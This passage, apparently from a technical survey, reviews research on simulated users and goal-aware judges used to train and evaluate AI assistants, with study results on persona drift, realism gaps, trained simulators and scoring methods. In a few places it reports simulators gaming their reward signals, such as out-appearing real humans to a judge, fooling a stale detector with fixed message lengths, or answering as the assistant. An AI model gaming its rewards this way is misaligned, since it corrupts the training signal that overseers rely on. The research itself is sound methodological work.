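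An assistant's reply can be enough to make a simulated user drift from its goal. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 2,000 conversations that began with a factual question, such as who sang a certain song. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and offered to help with something else. GPT-4o, playing the user, kept to its original question 71 percent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 89 percent.

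In another test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided answering only 39 percent of the time. Otherwise it answered as if it were the assistant. Naous and colleagues have no human results for either test, and some real people would surely have guessed, but a simulator that solves the user's problem for the assistant is no use for training.

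A simulated user can also drift from its persona. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, found that models playing patients, students and chat partners often contradicted what they had said earlier or abandoned the persona. They built three automatic measures of consistency, checked them against human annotations, and used them as rewards in reinforcement learning. The training cut inconsistency by over 55 percent. A consistent patient is easier to score against a fixed record. But real patients also contradict themselves, and a reward for consistency would discourage simulated patients from doing the same.

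Omissions may be the most damaging kind of drift for preference training. Suppose the record describes someone who needs a cover letter for a part-time job, but the simulator never mentions the hours. The judge, which has the record, marks the letter down for not reflecting them, although the assistant could have learned about them only by asking. If this happens often, training teaches the assistant to ask about things a real applicant would have stated.

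### Role-played customers compared with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well role-played users resemble people by giving both the same goals and the same assistant. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a retailer, and a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three separate groups each covering every task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

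They summarize the comparison in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts concern behavior: communication style, how much information the user gives, how the user handles clarification, and how the user reacts to errors. Each behavioral part averages several measures. For a measure with the value *M* among simulated users and *H* among people, the score is

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

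Equal values give 100. People were polite in 15.3 percent of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0 percent, so the formula gives about 48 for politeness. The index then combines the four behavioral scores with two others:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big)$$

ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, since developers often have simulators rate the agent too.

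One group of people compared with another scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and its average hides a much lower score of 45.1 for communication style. GPT-4o illustrates the behavior behind such numbers:

| Share of user messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

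When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers more often politely offered to try another way. Most general-purpose simulators therefore made the agent's work easier. It succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with a simulator.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than GPT-5. Models with better general ability, as rated on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, tended to have a higher index only within OpenAI's GPT series. Zhou and colleagues also used their findings to write a prompt meant to make GPT-5-mini act more like a real customer, and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviors moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small trial of one prompt, so a better one may exist.

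The human participants in the comparison were crowdworkers playing a customer from written instructions, and none of them had a flight to change. A traveler who stood to lose money might be more impatient than they were, or might supply every booking number at once. Zhou and colleagues also counted behaviors largely by matching words, so an angry remark about something else could be counted as a reaction to the agent's error.

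### The range of behavior among real users

A simulator can match real users on average without matching how they vary. For example, one that is slightly polite in every conversation could have the same overall rate of polite messages as a population in which a few people are very polite and most are curt. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), Mehri, Laban and colleagues looked for this kind of difference in 24 simulators.

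They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, and had each simulator start from the same goals. A language model described the user's behavior in every conversation, including how the user made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. The researchers turned these descriptions into vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behavior. If *P* gives the share of real users in each cluster and *Q* the share of simulated users, the difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

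$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The measure is zero when the shares are the same, and it grows when the simulator misses common behaviors or produces ones that people rarely show. To check the clusters, 15 annotators saw three descriptions at a time, two from the same cluster, and picked out the odd one 86.7 percent of the time.

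| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Even the best simulators were far from real users, especially in writing. Larger models were consistently closer to real users in only two families, and in the Llama family the 8-billion-parameter model was closer than the 70-billion-parameter one. Many simulators were also much closer to one another than any of them was to real users, so replacing one with another may change little. However, mixing conversations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lowered the coding divergence to 0.226.

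Mehri and colleagues examined which user behaviors Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated accurately in coding conversations. It asked for alternatives and rejected proposed solutions about as often as people did. But it seldom reproduced people's terse messages and flat commands, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that people rarely expressed. An assistant trained with this simulator would get little practice responding to someone who, for example, pastes only an error message after a script crashes.

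Part of the measured gap may come from the assistants, because the real users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while every simulated user talked to the much newer Qwen3.5-122B. A person may keep correcting the assistant because an older model keeps making mistakes. The comparison between real users doesn't remove this difference, because both groups of real users come from WildChat.

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected *ConvApparel*, a dataset of more than 4,000 conversations about shopping for clothes. They randomly assigned each participant to a helpful shopping assistant or to one they had deliberately made to misread keywords and search poorly. Afterward, participants reviewed their conversations and reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at every turn.

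The researchers then tested three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. One had only written instructions, another also saw similar human conversations as examples, and a third was fine-tuned on the transcripts. In a blog post also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the simulator with only instructions stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The two that had learned from human conversations became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, even when all those conversations were with the good assistant. A detector still identified nearly all simulated conversations as synthetic, partly because of their flawless grammar.

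A simulated shopper's patience can hide the effect of a bad answer in training. If the shopper rephrases the request every time, an assistant that misreads the request twice can still reach a good outcome, whereas a real shopper might have left. The ConvApparel participants were paid contractors told to act as if they meant to buy something, so their patience may also differ from that of real shoppers. Meshi and Goldman add that nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator must be to train a good assistant.

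### Fine-tuning on the user's side of the conversation

UserLM is a trained simulator that Naous and colleagues built by reversing the usual roles. An assistant model learns to write the assistant's replies, and UserLM learns to write the user's messages. The training data came from WildChat. GPT-4o read each conversation and wrote a high-level intent, *z*, much like the summaries that Suh and colleagues used as hidden goals. For a conversation with *K* user messages *u* and assistant replies *a*, training maximizes

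$$\sum_{i=1}^{K+1} \log p_\theta\big(u_i \mid z,\, u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{i-1}, a_{i-1}\big)$$

The extra item, *u* with index *K* + 1, marks the end of the conversation, so the model also learns when people stop. Naous and colleagues trained the model on 343,951 conversations and kept each person's conversations in a single split, so no test user appeared in the training data.

Simulated users trained from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, did better than those trained from an assistant model. Among those trained from an assistant model, the 8-billion-parameter version predicted real users' messages less accurately than the 1-billion-parameter version. This fits the finding that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how realistically it simulates users.

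| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different words across opening messages | 66.1% | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Word overlap with the stated intent | 9.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote it | 0.04% | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy in ending conversations (F1, out of 100) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | n/a |

UserLM-8b also kept to its question and to the user's role about 94 percent of the time in the two drift tests. The prompted models here had instructions similar to those of CollabLLM's simulator, to split information across messages and make occasional typos, but the detector still identified nearly all of their messages as machine-written.

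Naous and colleagues chose high-level intents because a model given every detail tended to repeat the details. A short intent leaves the simulator with little to leak. But when the assistant asks about something the intent doesn't cover, the simulator has to make up an answer, and a judge working from the original record won't have that answer.

This problem appears in the experiment that Naous and colleagues offer as evidence of realism. Simulated users brought 65 math and programming tasks to GPT-4o, which scored 74.6 percent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. The researchers conclude that realistic users expose weaknesses in the assistant. However, UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76 percent of the required information, compared with roughly 85 percent for GPT-4o, and added demands that were not in the task, such as a name for the function or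 a ban on certain commands. Real programmers make such demands too, but the experiment didn't include human users, so it isn't clear how much of the 17-point drop comes from realistic behavior and how much from missing or invented requirements.

UserLM-8b had mixed results in other researchers' tests. When given exact instructions, it scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent, and it put nearly twice as many names and order numbers in each message as people did. In Mehri and colleagues' study, its writing was the closest to that of real users among all 24 simulators, at 0.411. However, it had an advantage because that study used broad goals taken from WildChat, which overlaps with UserLM's training data.

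A simulator trained on chat logs can represent only the people in them. UserLM's users came from 192 countries, but Naous and colleagues kept only English conversations, all with ChatGPT, so people who normally write in Arabic or Spanish appear only if they chose to write in English. The researchers note that people write differently depending on their first language and region, and that UserLM imitates a general audience rather than any particular group. Chat logs also leave out people who avoid chatbots, and probably include few who tried one once and gave up. Training on logs also creates a privacy risk, because a model can reproduce personal details that someone typed.

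### Rewarding a simulator for passing as a particular person

Fine-tuning teaches a simulator to predict the exact message a person wrote, although the same person could have written many others. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose instead teaching it to write something that a judge can't tell apart from the person's own message. Their method, Turing-RL, is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

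They began with Qwen3-8B and fine-tuned it on real messages, as a starting point for reinforcement learning. During training, the simulator sees some of a person's earlier messages, a persona that another model inferred from them, and the current conversation. It writes several candidate replies. A much larger model compares each candidate with the real reply and gives a score *s* from 1, when the real reply seems more likely to be the person's, to 7, when the candidate does. The reward is

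$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

Scores above 5 earn nothing extra. In early experiments, the researchers found that a simulator could learn to look more human to the judge than the real person did, and the cap is meant to discourage that.

They trained one version on PRISM, a collection of conversations between AI models and 1,500 people in 75 countries, and another on Reddit discussions. For evaluation, 360 people saw a person's earlier messages and two possible replies, and chose the one they thought was real. A simulator that nobody could detect would win half the time:

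| Share of choices won by the simulated reply | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for matching the real reply's content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

In chat, people picked the simulated reply over the one a person had actually written more than half the time, with a margin of error of 5 points. This is an odd success, because it suggests that Turing-RL learned what readers expect a user to sound like. In one published example, the real person abruptly changed the subject, while every model stayed on the previous topic. Staying on topic is more plausible, but a simulator that always does so would never prepare an assistant for a change of subject.

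Passing as a person is also different from pursuing that person's goal. Turing-RL gives its simulator a history and a persona, but no hidden goal. Wang and colleagues found that a simulator with only the persona seemed about as human as one that also had the history, but matched the content of real replies less well. In task-oriented conversations, they measured human-likeness and similarity but not whether the user completed the task. To use Turing-RL for hidden-goal training, a developer would have to add a goal and a way to check that the simulator expresses it. The researchers also warn that a model trained to sound like a specific person would be useful for impersonation.

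### Staying on task while sounding natural

Gul and colleagues tried to combine the reliability of prompted models with the manner of trained ones. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts with fine-tuning on WildChat and continues with reinforcement learning, using the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times \big(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}\big)$$

The quality reward is 0 if the simulator copies its goal, repeats an earlier message or starts acting as the assistant, and this cancels the other rewards. Coverage is the share of sub-goals that the user's messages convey. To discourage paraphrasing, the simulator gets only an abstract version of the goal, while the coverage judge gets the full list of sub-goals. The termination reward favors stopping after the user has conveyed all the sub-goals and penalizes stopping earlier.

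A small classifier labels conversations as simulated or real, and the simulator earns a reward for naturalness when its conversations are labeled real. Gul and colleagues retrain the classifier every 25 steps. Without retraining, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths that fooled the old classifier but little else.

They call a conversation valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, conveys at least 80 percent of the sub-goals and fools at least one of three detectors:

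| | Sub-goals conveyed | Fooled a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, prompted | 85.8% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser-14B | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0, fine-tuning only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

UserLM-8b and SFTUser-14B, a simulator that Suh and colleagues trained on WildChat, sound far more like users than the prompted models do, but they leave out more of the goal. UserLM-2.0 improves on both counts, and 100 valid conversations with it cost an estimated 11 cents, compared with $205 for GPT-5.6-Sol.

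The gain in naturalness is less certain than the gain in coverage. A conversation needs to pass only one of three detectors to count as natural, and reinforcement learning made UserLM-2.0 easier for two of them to detect. One of those two, a classifier trained specifically to recognize UserLM-2.0's conversations, gave them an average 25.3 percent probability of being real before reinforcement learning and 9.4 percent after. The improvement came from the third detector, Pangram, a commercial tool for detecting machine-written text. UserLM-2.0 may have learned to sound less like an assistant while developing regular patterns of its own.

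Gul and colleagues also tried using a language model to judge naturalness, but this worked worse than having no naturalness reward. Without the reward, 42.0 percent of conversations fooled a detector, compared with 14.0 and 24.5 percent for two versions of the language-model judge. Turing-RL also uses a language-model judge, yet it did well with human readers. The results may be compatible, because Turing-RL's judge was much larger and was given the person's earlier messages, and because trained detectors can pick up patterns that people miss. A simulator could satisfy human readers and still be predictable enough for an assistant to adapt to its patterns during training.

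The conflict between staying on task and sounding natural gets worse as goals become more detailed. The share of UserLM-2.0's conversations that were valid fell from 91 percent with one sub-goal to 13 percent with seven. For real users, the share with seven was 82 percent. Seven sub-goals is still few for this kind of training, since Pranav M R and colleagues' simulated users worked from at least 20 details, and CollabLLM's worked from a whole article.

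## How responses are scored against the hidden goal

However well a simulated user expresses its goal, training depends on the score that a judge gives each answer. A goal-aware judge has the hidden goal, but the goal rarely settles the score by itself. If the record contains a finished solution, the judge mainly has to compare two texts. If it contains only a description of a person, the judge has to guess what that person would think of an answer on a subject the description may not mention. The four common scoring methods differ in how much the judge has to guess:

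| Scoring method | What the judge has | What the judge has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | A finished solution | Which differences matter |
| Checklist | Separate requirements taken from the goal | Whether the answer meets each one |
| Persona | A description of the user | What this user would want here |
| The simulated user's own rating | The conversation, often with a short intent | How satisfied the user would be |

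### Comparison with a reference solution

For a math problem, the reference is the known answer, and a program can often check it without a language model. Longer texts require a measure of resemblance. CollabLLM's judge compares the assistant's draft with the original article, but a developer can also compare texts through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. Pranav M R and colleagues do this to check whether their assistant's questions improved the final image description:

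$$\Delta = \text{sim}(\text{final}, \text{reference}) - \text{sim}(\text{initial}, \text{reference})$$

Here *sim* is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The user's request already resembles the reference, so subtracting its similarity leaves only the improvement made after the request. If the request has a similarity of 0.70 and the final description 0.82, the gain is 0.12. The embedding model also accepts pictures, so the researchers could compare the generated image with the original photograph in the same way.

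This kind of score takes little compute, but it combines every difference into one number. In the road sign example, a description with the horse and buggy facing left would probably score almost as high as a correct one, even though someone copying the sign needs the right direction. Pranav M R and colleagues use similarity only to evaluate results and base the training reward on a checklist.

### A checklist drawn from the goal

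At the end of a conversation in the image task, the assistant writes a full description *y* of the image. From that description, the judge answers the yes-or-no question for each hidden detail, such as whether the sign has a black outline. Let *w* be a detail's importance weight, let χ be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let *H* be the set of hidden details. Pranav M R and colleagues define the recovered utility as

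$$u_{\text{rec}}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i\, \chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}$$

The score is the weighted share of the hidden details that appear in the result. Suppose the program had hidden only three details of the road sign: the horse and buggy (weight 0.9), the black outline (0.7) and the tree (0.5). One assistant learns about the outline and the tree but never asks what the sign shows. Another learns about the horse and buggy and the outline but misses the tree.

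| | Weighted | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and tree | (0.7 + 0.5) / 2.1 = 0.57 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Horse and buggy, and outline | (0.9 + 0.7) / 2.1 = 0.76 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

In training, the researchers gave every detail the same weight, so these two assistants would earn the same reward even though one left out the main subject. They report that weighted and equal scores correlate at 0.985 or higher and rank all test conditions in the same order. The choice of weighting therefore hardly affects the averages, though it can affect the score for a single picture.

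The formula counts only hidden details. Pranav M R and colleagues instruct the assistant to keep everything in the original request, and assume that it does. If the visible details carry a share *c* of the total weight, the user's whole utility is then *c* + (1 − *c*) *u*_rec, so the two utilities rise together. But an assistant that dropped the two birds from the request while asking about the sky would lose no reward. The formula also doesn't penalize adding something the user never wanted, unless it contradicts one of the hidden details.

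A checklist score depends little on the judge's taste, and a developer can see why an answer scored as it did. Checklists suit goals that divide into separate facts. For the retirement speech, a checklist could include the colleague's name, the years of service and a serious tone. A speech could meet all three requirements and still be dull, because whether it is moving depends on how its parts work together.

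### Adding context to a request

Most existing prompts don't include a complete goal, so developers who want to use them have to add one. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested what happens when a judge gets such an addition. They had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models. About 76 percent were open-ended, and 18 percent lacked information that any answer would need. Three models agreed that 1,881 queries needed more context. For each of these, a model wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. A request for help with a first pumpkin pie, for example, led to questions about diet, number of servings and time. GPT-4o then chose a consistent set of answers, one for each question.

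The researchers compared three pairs of models under three conditions: the context was given to nobody, to only the judges, or to both the judges and the models answering the query. For each pair, five AI judges rated answers to all the queries, and three people rated each of 100 examples per condition.

The condition in which only the judges see the context is the closest to hidden-goal training, because the assistant doesn't get the goal. The answers there are the same kind that the models give with no context, so a change in the result comes from the judging:

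| Wins for the first and second model (%) | Judge | No context | Judge sees context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | AI | 39–53 | 54–46 |
| | People | 40–49 | 41–51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | AI | 47–47 | 45–55 |
| | People | 59–38 | 46–36 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | AI | 55–39 | 47–53 |
| | People | 39–54 | 37–50 |

Giving AI judges the context reversed two of their rankings and turned a near tie into a clear lead for Llama, while human raters kept preferring the same model in every pair. The small human samples may have hidden a modest change, but AI judges seem to react to added context much more strongly than people do. When the models also saw the context, GPT-4o overtook Gemini among human raters, by 53 to 33 percent. That reversal reflects how well GPT-4o adapts its answers, as well as any change in the judging.

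Context also made judges agree more often. Malaviya and colleagues measured the average share of judges who sided with the majority. When only the judges saw the context, this share rose by 8 to 11 points among AI judges and by 3 to 5 points among people, though the human increase was not statistically significant for any pair. The human figures without context, 66 to 71 percent, were low, since the share is already 67 percent when two out of three people agree. With context, judges also cited style, length or formatting less often and content more often.

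Greater agreement shows that the judges shared a standard, but models had written it. To check the standard, 251 people reviewed the context for 154 of the queries. They found about 90 percent of the answer sets realistic and about 76 percent of the follow-up questions important.

The study also offers evidence about which users a model's answers suit best when it has no information about them. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different kinds of people. The ratings were higher for Western users, young and middle-aged adults, and people with higher incomes. They were also higher for users with a basic understanding of the subject than for experts. Gemini's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is weak.

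Developers have since started using this kind of information in training as well as evaluation. Pranav M R and colleagues' checklist rewards the assistant for information it could have obtained by asking. Other pipelines give the judge a description of the user when it labels preference pairs.

### A judge given a persona

A persona usually gives a judge less useful information than answers to follow-up questions do, because nobody wrote the persona with the request in mind. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) calls this problem persona sparsity. For instance, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't help a judge much in predicting what they like to drink.

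They tested AI judges on choices that real people had made. The judge received a person's profile and two responses, and had to pick the one that the person had preferred or given. It also stated how certain it was on a scale from 1 to 100. GPT-4, the best of the four models overall, gave these results:

| | Agreement with the person | Cases with high certainty | Agreement on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
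| Preferred chatbot responses (PRISM) | 72.8% | 120 of 991 | 90.8% |
| Survey answers (OpinionQA) | 63.5% | 480 of 3,015 | 80.4% |
| Reactions to upsetting news stories | 59.1% | 4 of 506 | 100% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 scored 94.6 percent on a fourth dataset, made from Reddit posts, but one of the two responses openly reflected the profile, so the task tested reading comprehension more than the ability to predict a preference.

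GPT-4 was more accurate when it reported high certainty, which suggests that developers could keep only the high-certainty labels. On PRISM, however, this would discard 88 percent of them. The method also fails with some models, such as GPT-3.5, which reported high certainty in most cases but was hardly more accurate on them, or even less accurate.

Another test in the study suggests that the profile may contribute less than these figures imply. Dong and colleagues reduced each profile to its least important feature and ran the judges again. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right in 723 of 995 cases (72.7 percent), almost the same as with the full profile, so it must have relied mainly on which response looked better in general. Its high-certainty answers were still 88 percent accurate, probably because most people would have made the same choice in those cases. The full profile did help elsewhere, adding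 about five points to GPT-4's accuracy on the survey questions and to that of another model, Command R+, on PRISM.

People given the same profiles were about as accurate as GPT-4. On 300 survey questions, the majority vote of three crowdworkers matched the real person's answer 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent for GPT-4. Accuracy therefore seems to be limited by how little information the profiles contain, which a stronger judge can't change.

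### Personas inferred from real choices

One way to get a more informative persona is to infer it from what a person has already chosen. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe!*, do this for people who left only a few recorded preferences, often between 5 and 15 pairs. Their method has three steps:

1. A model guesses which response in each pair the user preferred and explains why. The program discards the explanation if the guess was wrong. It repeats this 10 times and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
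2. From these explanations, the model writes a persona.
3. The program selects some of the user's past choices to show the judge as examples, again by testing which ones improve its predictions.

Checking an explanation against held-out choices matters because a single pair seldom shows why the person preferred one answer. Someone who picks the shorter of two answers may like brevity, or may have found an error in the longer one. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. An explanation that predicts the person's other choices is more likely to be correct, though with so few pairs a wrong explanation can also predict them.

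They tested the method on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and 723 participants in PRISM. The test kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed, so it was much harder than Dong and colleagues' test. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, accuracy was:

| What the judge used | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and responses only | 56.7% | 54.4% |
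| Demographic profile | n/a | 53.9% |
| Inferred persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples of past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Inferred persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The margin of error is about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. With this judge, the improvement came from the examples, and the written persona added nothing. Personas helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama more. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7 to 59.2 percent when it generated them using instructions optimized on the larger model.

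The inferred personas were also only loosely tied to the people behind them. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each persona strongly matched such a statement. For personas from the 70-billion-parameter model, it accepted 56.1 percent when the statement came from the same person and 46 to 47 percent when it came from a random other participant. Much of a typical persona would therefore fit many other users.

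A reward model trained on many people's choices, with no information about the individual user, reached 71.5 percent on Chatbot Arena and 63.5 percent on PRISM. The general preferences of a service's users predicted choices better than these attempts to describe each user. A judge in hidden-goal training can therefore score well against human choices while barely using the goal. A developer can test for this by giving the judge another user's goal and counting how many of its decisions change.

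### How FSPO makes its labels consistent

FSPO, or few-shot preference optimization, trains a model to adapt to a new user from a handful of that user's choices. Training requires many users with many labeled pairs each, which would be expensive to collect from people. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, generated more than a million such labels with language models. For their most general task, they built the data as follows:

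1. Combine an age, a location and a gender, and write 30 personas for each combination, 1,500 in all.
2. Write questions that anyone might ask, and others that only people with a certain trait would ask, such as an elderly person's question about retirement.
3. List several viewpoints on each question and write a response from each. For a question about learning to cook, one response might recommend videos and another a class.
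4. Have an AI judge with the persona choose between two responses. Ask again with the responses in the opposite order, and discard the pair if the choice changes.

The researchers had the judge compare responses because they found scores on a fixed scale noisy and inaccurate. They also told it to ignore length, since many of the responses were short for technical reasons.

Sparse personas could also make Singh and colleagues' labels inconsistent. If a persona doesn't mention food, the judge may choose vegan cakes for one question and a steakhouse for another. To prevent this, they gave GPT-4o each persona with a pair of responses. If the persona didn't determine the choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a fact to the persona that would lead a later judge to the same choice. The judge then relabeled all the pairs using the expanded persona.

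They measured the effect by having GPT-4o label each pair 10 times and calculating the entropy of its choices, which is 0 if it always chooses the same response and 0.69 if it chooses each half the time. The average fell from 0.64, about the entropy of a 66–34 split, to 0.13, about that of a 97–3 split.

The labels became consistent because GPT-4o had added randomly chosen preferences to the record where they were missing. This suits FSPO, because a model can learn to infer tastes from examples only if the examples follow from stable tastes. It matters less whether any real person has that combination of tastes. Consistency would not be enough for a pipeline meant to represent what people want, because random additions could produce a persona whose tastes rarely occur together, and the judge would still apply them reliably.

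Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because some overlap helps a model apply what it learns from one user to another. This could remove users with unusual tastes, for whom a general reward model already works worst. The researchers later tested FSPO with human participants, so the evidence for it does not come only from synthetic judges.

### The simulated user's own rating

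All of these methods use a judge that stands outside the conversation. The remaining option is to have the simulated user rate the assistant while talking to it. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators to do this, building on the lead author's earlier work on UserLM. Before each message, their simulator writes a latent evaluation state, a private assessment of the assistant's last reply. It contains:

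- a short thought in the user's voice
- a rating from 1 to 5
- whether the assistant followed the instructions (yes, no or partially)
- a reaction (critique, praise or neutral)
- a summary of any feedback in two to five words

In one example, the user wants to build a browser extension, and the assistant's code produces an error. The simulator rates the reply 1, notes that the JSON format is invalid, and then pastes the error message as its next turn.

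The training conversations came from WildChat, whose users left no ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore read each conversation up to a user's next message and inferred what the user had thought of the previous reply, producing 238,636 assessments. Of these, 14 percent recorded a critique and about 1 percent recorded praise. In the other 85 percent, the user had asked something else or moved on, so Gemini had to assign a rating without a stated opinion. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 base models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on the results.

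They then compared the simulators' ratings with Gemini's on conversations held out from training. The measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the replies in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated:

| | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | n/a |

Gemini's 0.49 is its correlation with reference ratings that Gemini also wrote. It saw the person's next message when writing the reference ratings, but not when playing the user. The modest correlation suggests that the next message contains a good deal of information about satisfaction that even a strong model can't predict. The whole table measures how well the simulators reproduce Gemini's reading of users, which may be wrong.

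For this reason, the separate check against real ratings is stronger evidence. It uses SimulatorArena, a collection of 909 conversations in which people got math tutoring or help with a document and then rated the assistant. The trained simulators' average ratings correlated with the users' ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same size. The improvement was statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. For all three trained models, the correlation was lower on documents, at 0.27 to 0.34, than on math.

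If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.4 would mean that about 64 percent of pairs of conversations were in the right order. That is better than chance, but preference training depends on this ordering, and over a third of the pairs would be wrong. The trained simulators also criticized only 55 to 60 percent of the replies that real people had criticized. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that simulated customers judged the agent more favorably than people did.

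Naous and colleagues tested whether such ratings are still good enough for training by using them as the reward for a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each training conversation began with a real user's first message and continued for up to three turns, and the reward was the average of its ratings. When they used an external judge, it was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then tested the assistant on 1,024 tasks, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark each one against a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements.

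| Simulated user (Gemma 3 4B) | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No training with a simulator | n/a | 28.8% |
| Prompted | External judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Its own rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned without ratings | External judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ratings | External judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ratings | Its own rating | 41.4% |

The clearest benefit of using the simulator's own ratings is that it took less than half the computation, because the simulator produces the rating and its message together. The five trained assistants scored within 1.7 points of one another, while repeated tests of a single assistant varied by up to about 1 point. Almost all of these combinations improved the assistant, so the result doesn't show that more accurate ratings lead to better training.

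The researchers told Gemini to consider only what a person could notice at a glance, such as format, length or a missing part, because users can't usually verify facts. This makes the ratings more realistic, but it also means that a confident, well-formatted mistake can get a 5. For example, a user who wants the correct drug dose may be fully satisfied with a wrong one.

### Learning from what real users write next

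A model produces the rating labels by interpreting real follow-up messages, but a developer can also train on those messages more directly. WildFeedback (2024) built preference pairs from the feedback that users gave during conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that Meta researchers developed for the same purpose. One rewrites an unsatisfactory answer according to the user's reply to it. The other scores answers with a reward model that accounts for a persona drawn from the user's earlier conversations. Jin and colleagues report that both methods, trained on conversations derived from WildChat, did better than strong baselines at personalization and at following instructions.

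In the PDF conversation described earlier, the reply "Can you do that for me?" could guide a rewrite in which the assistant says at once that it can't convert the website itself. Neither the person nor the developer has to write down a goal, and the correction comes from someone who had a real need.

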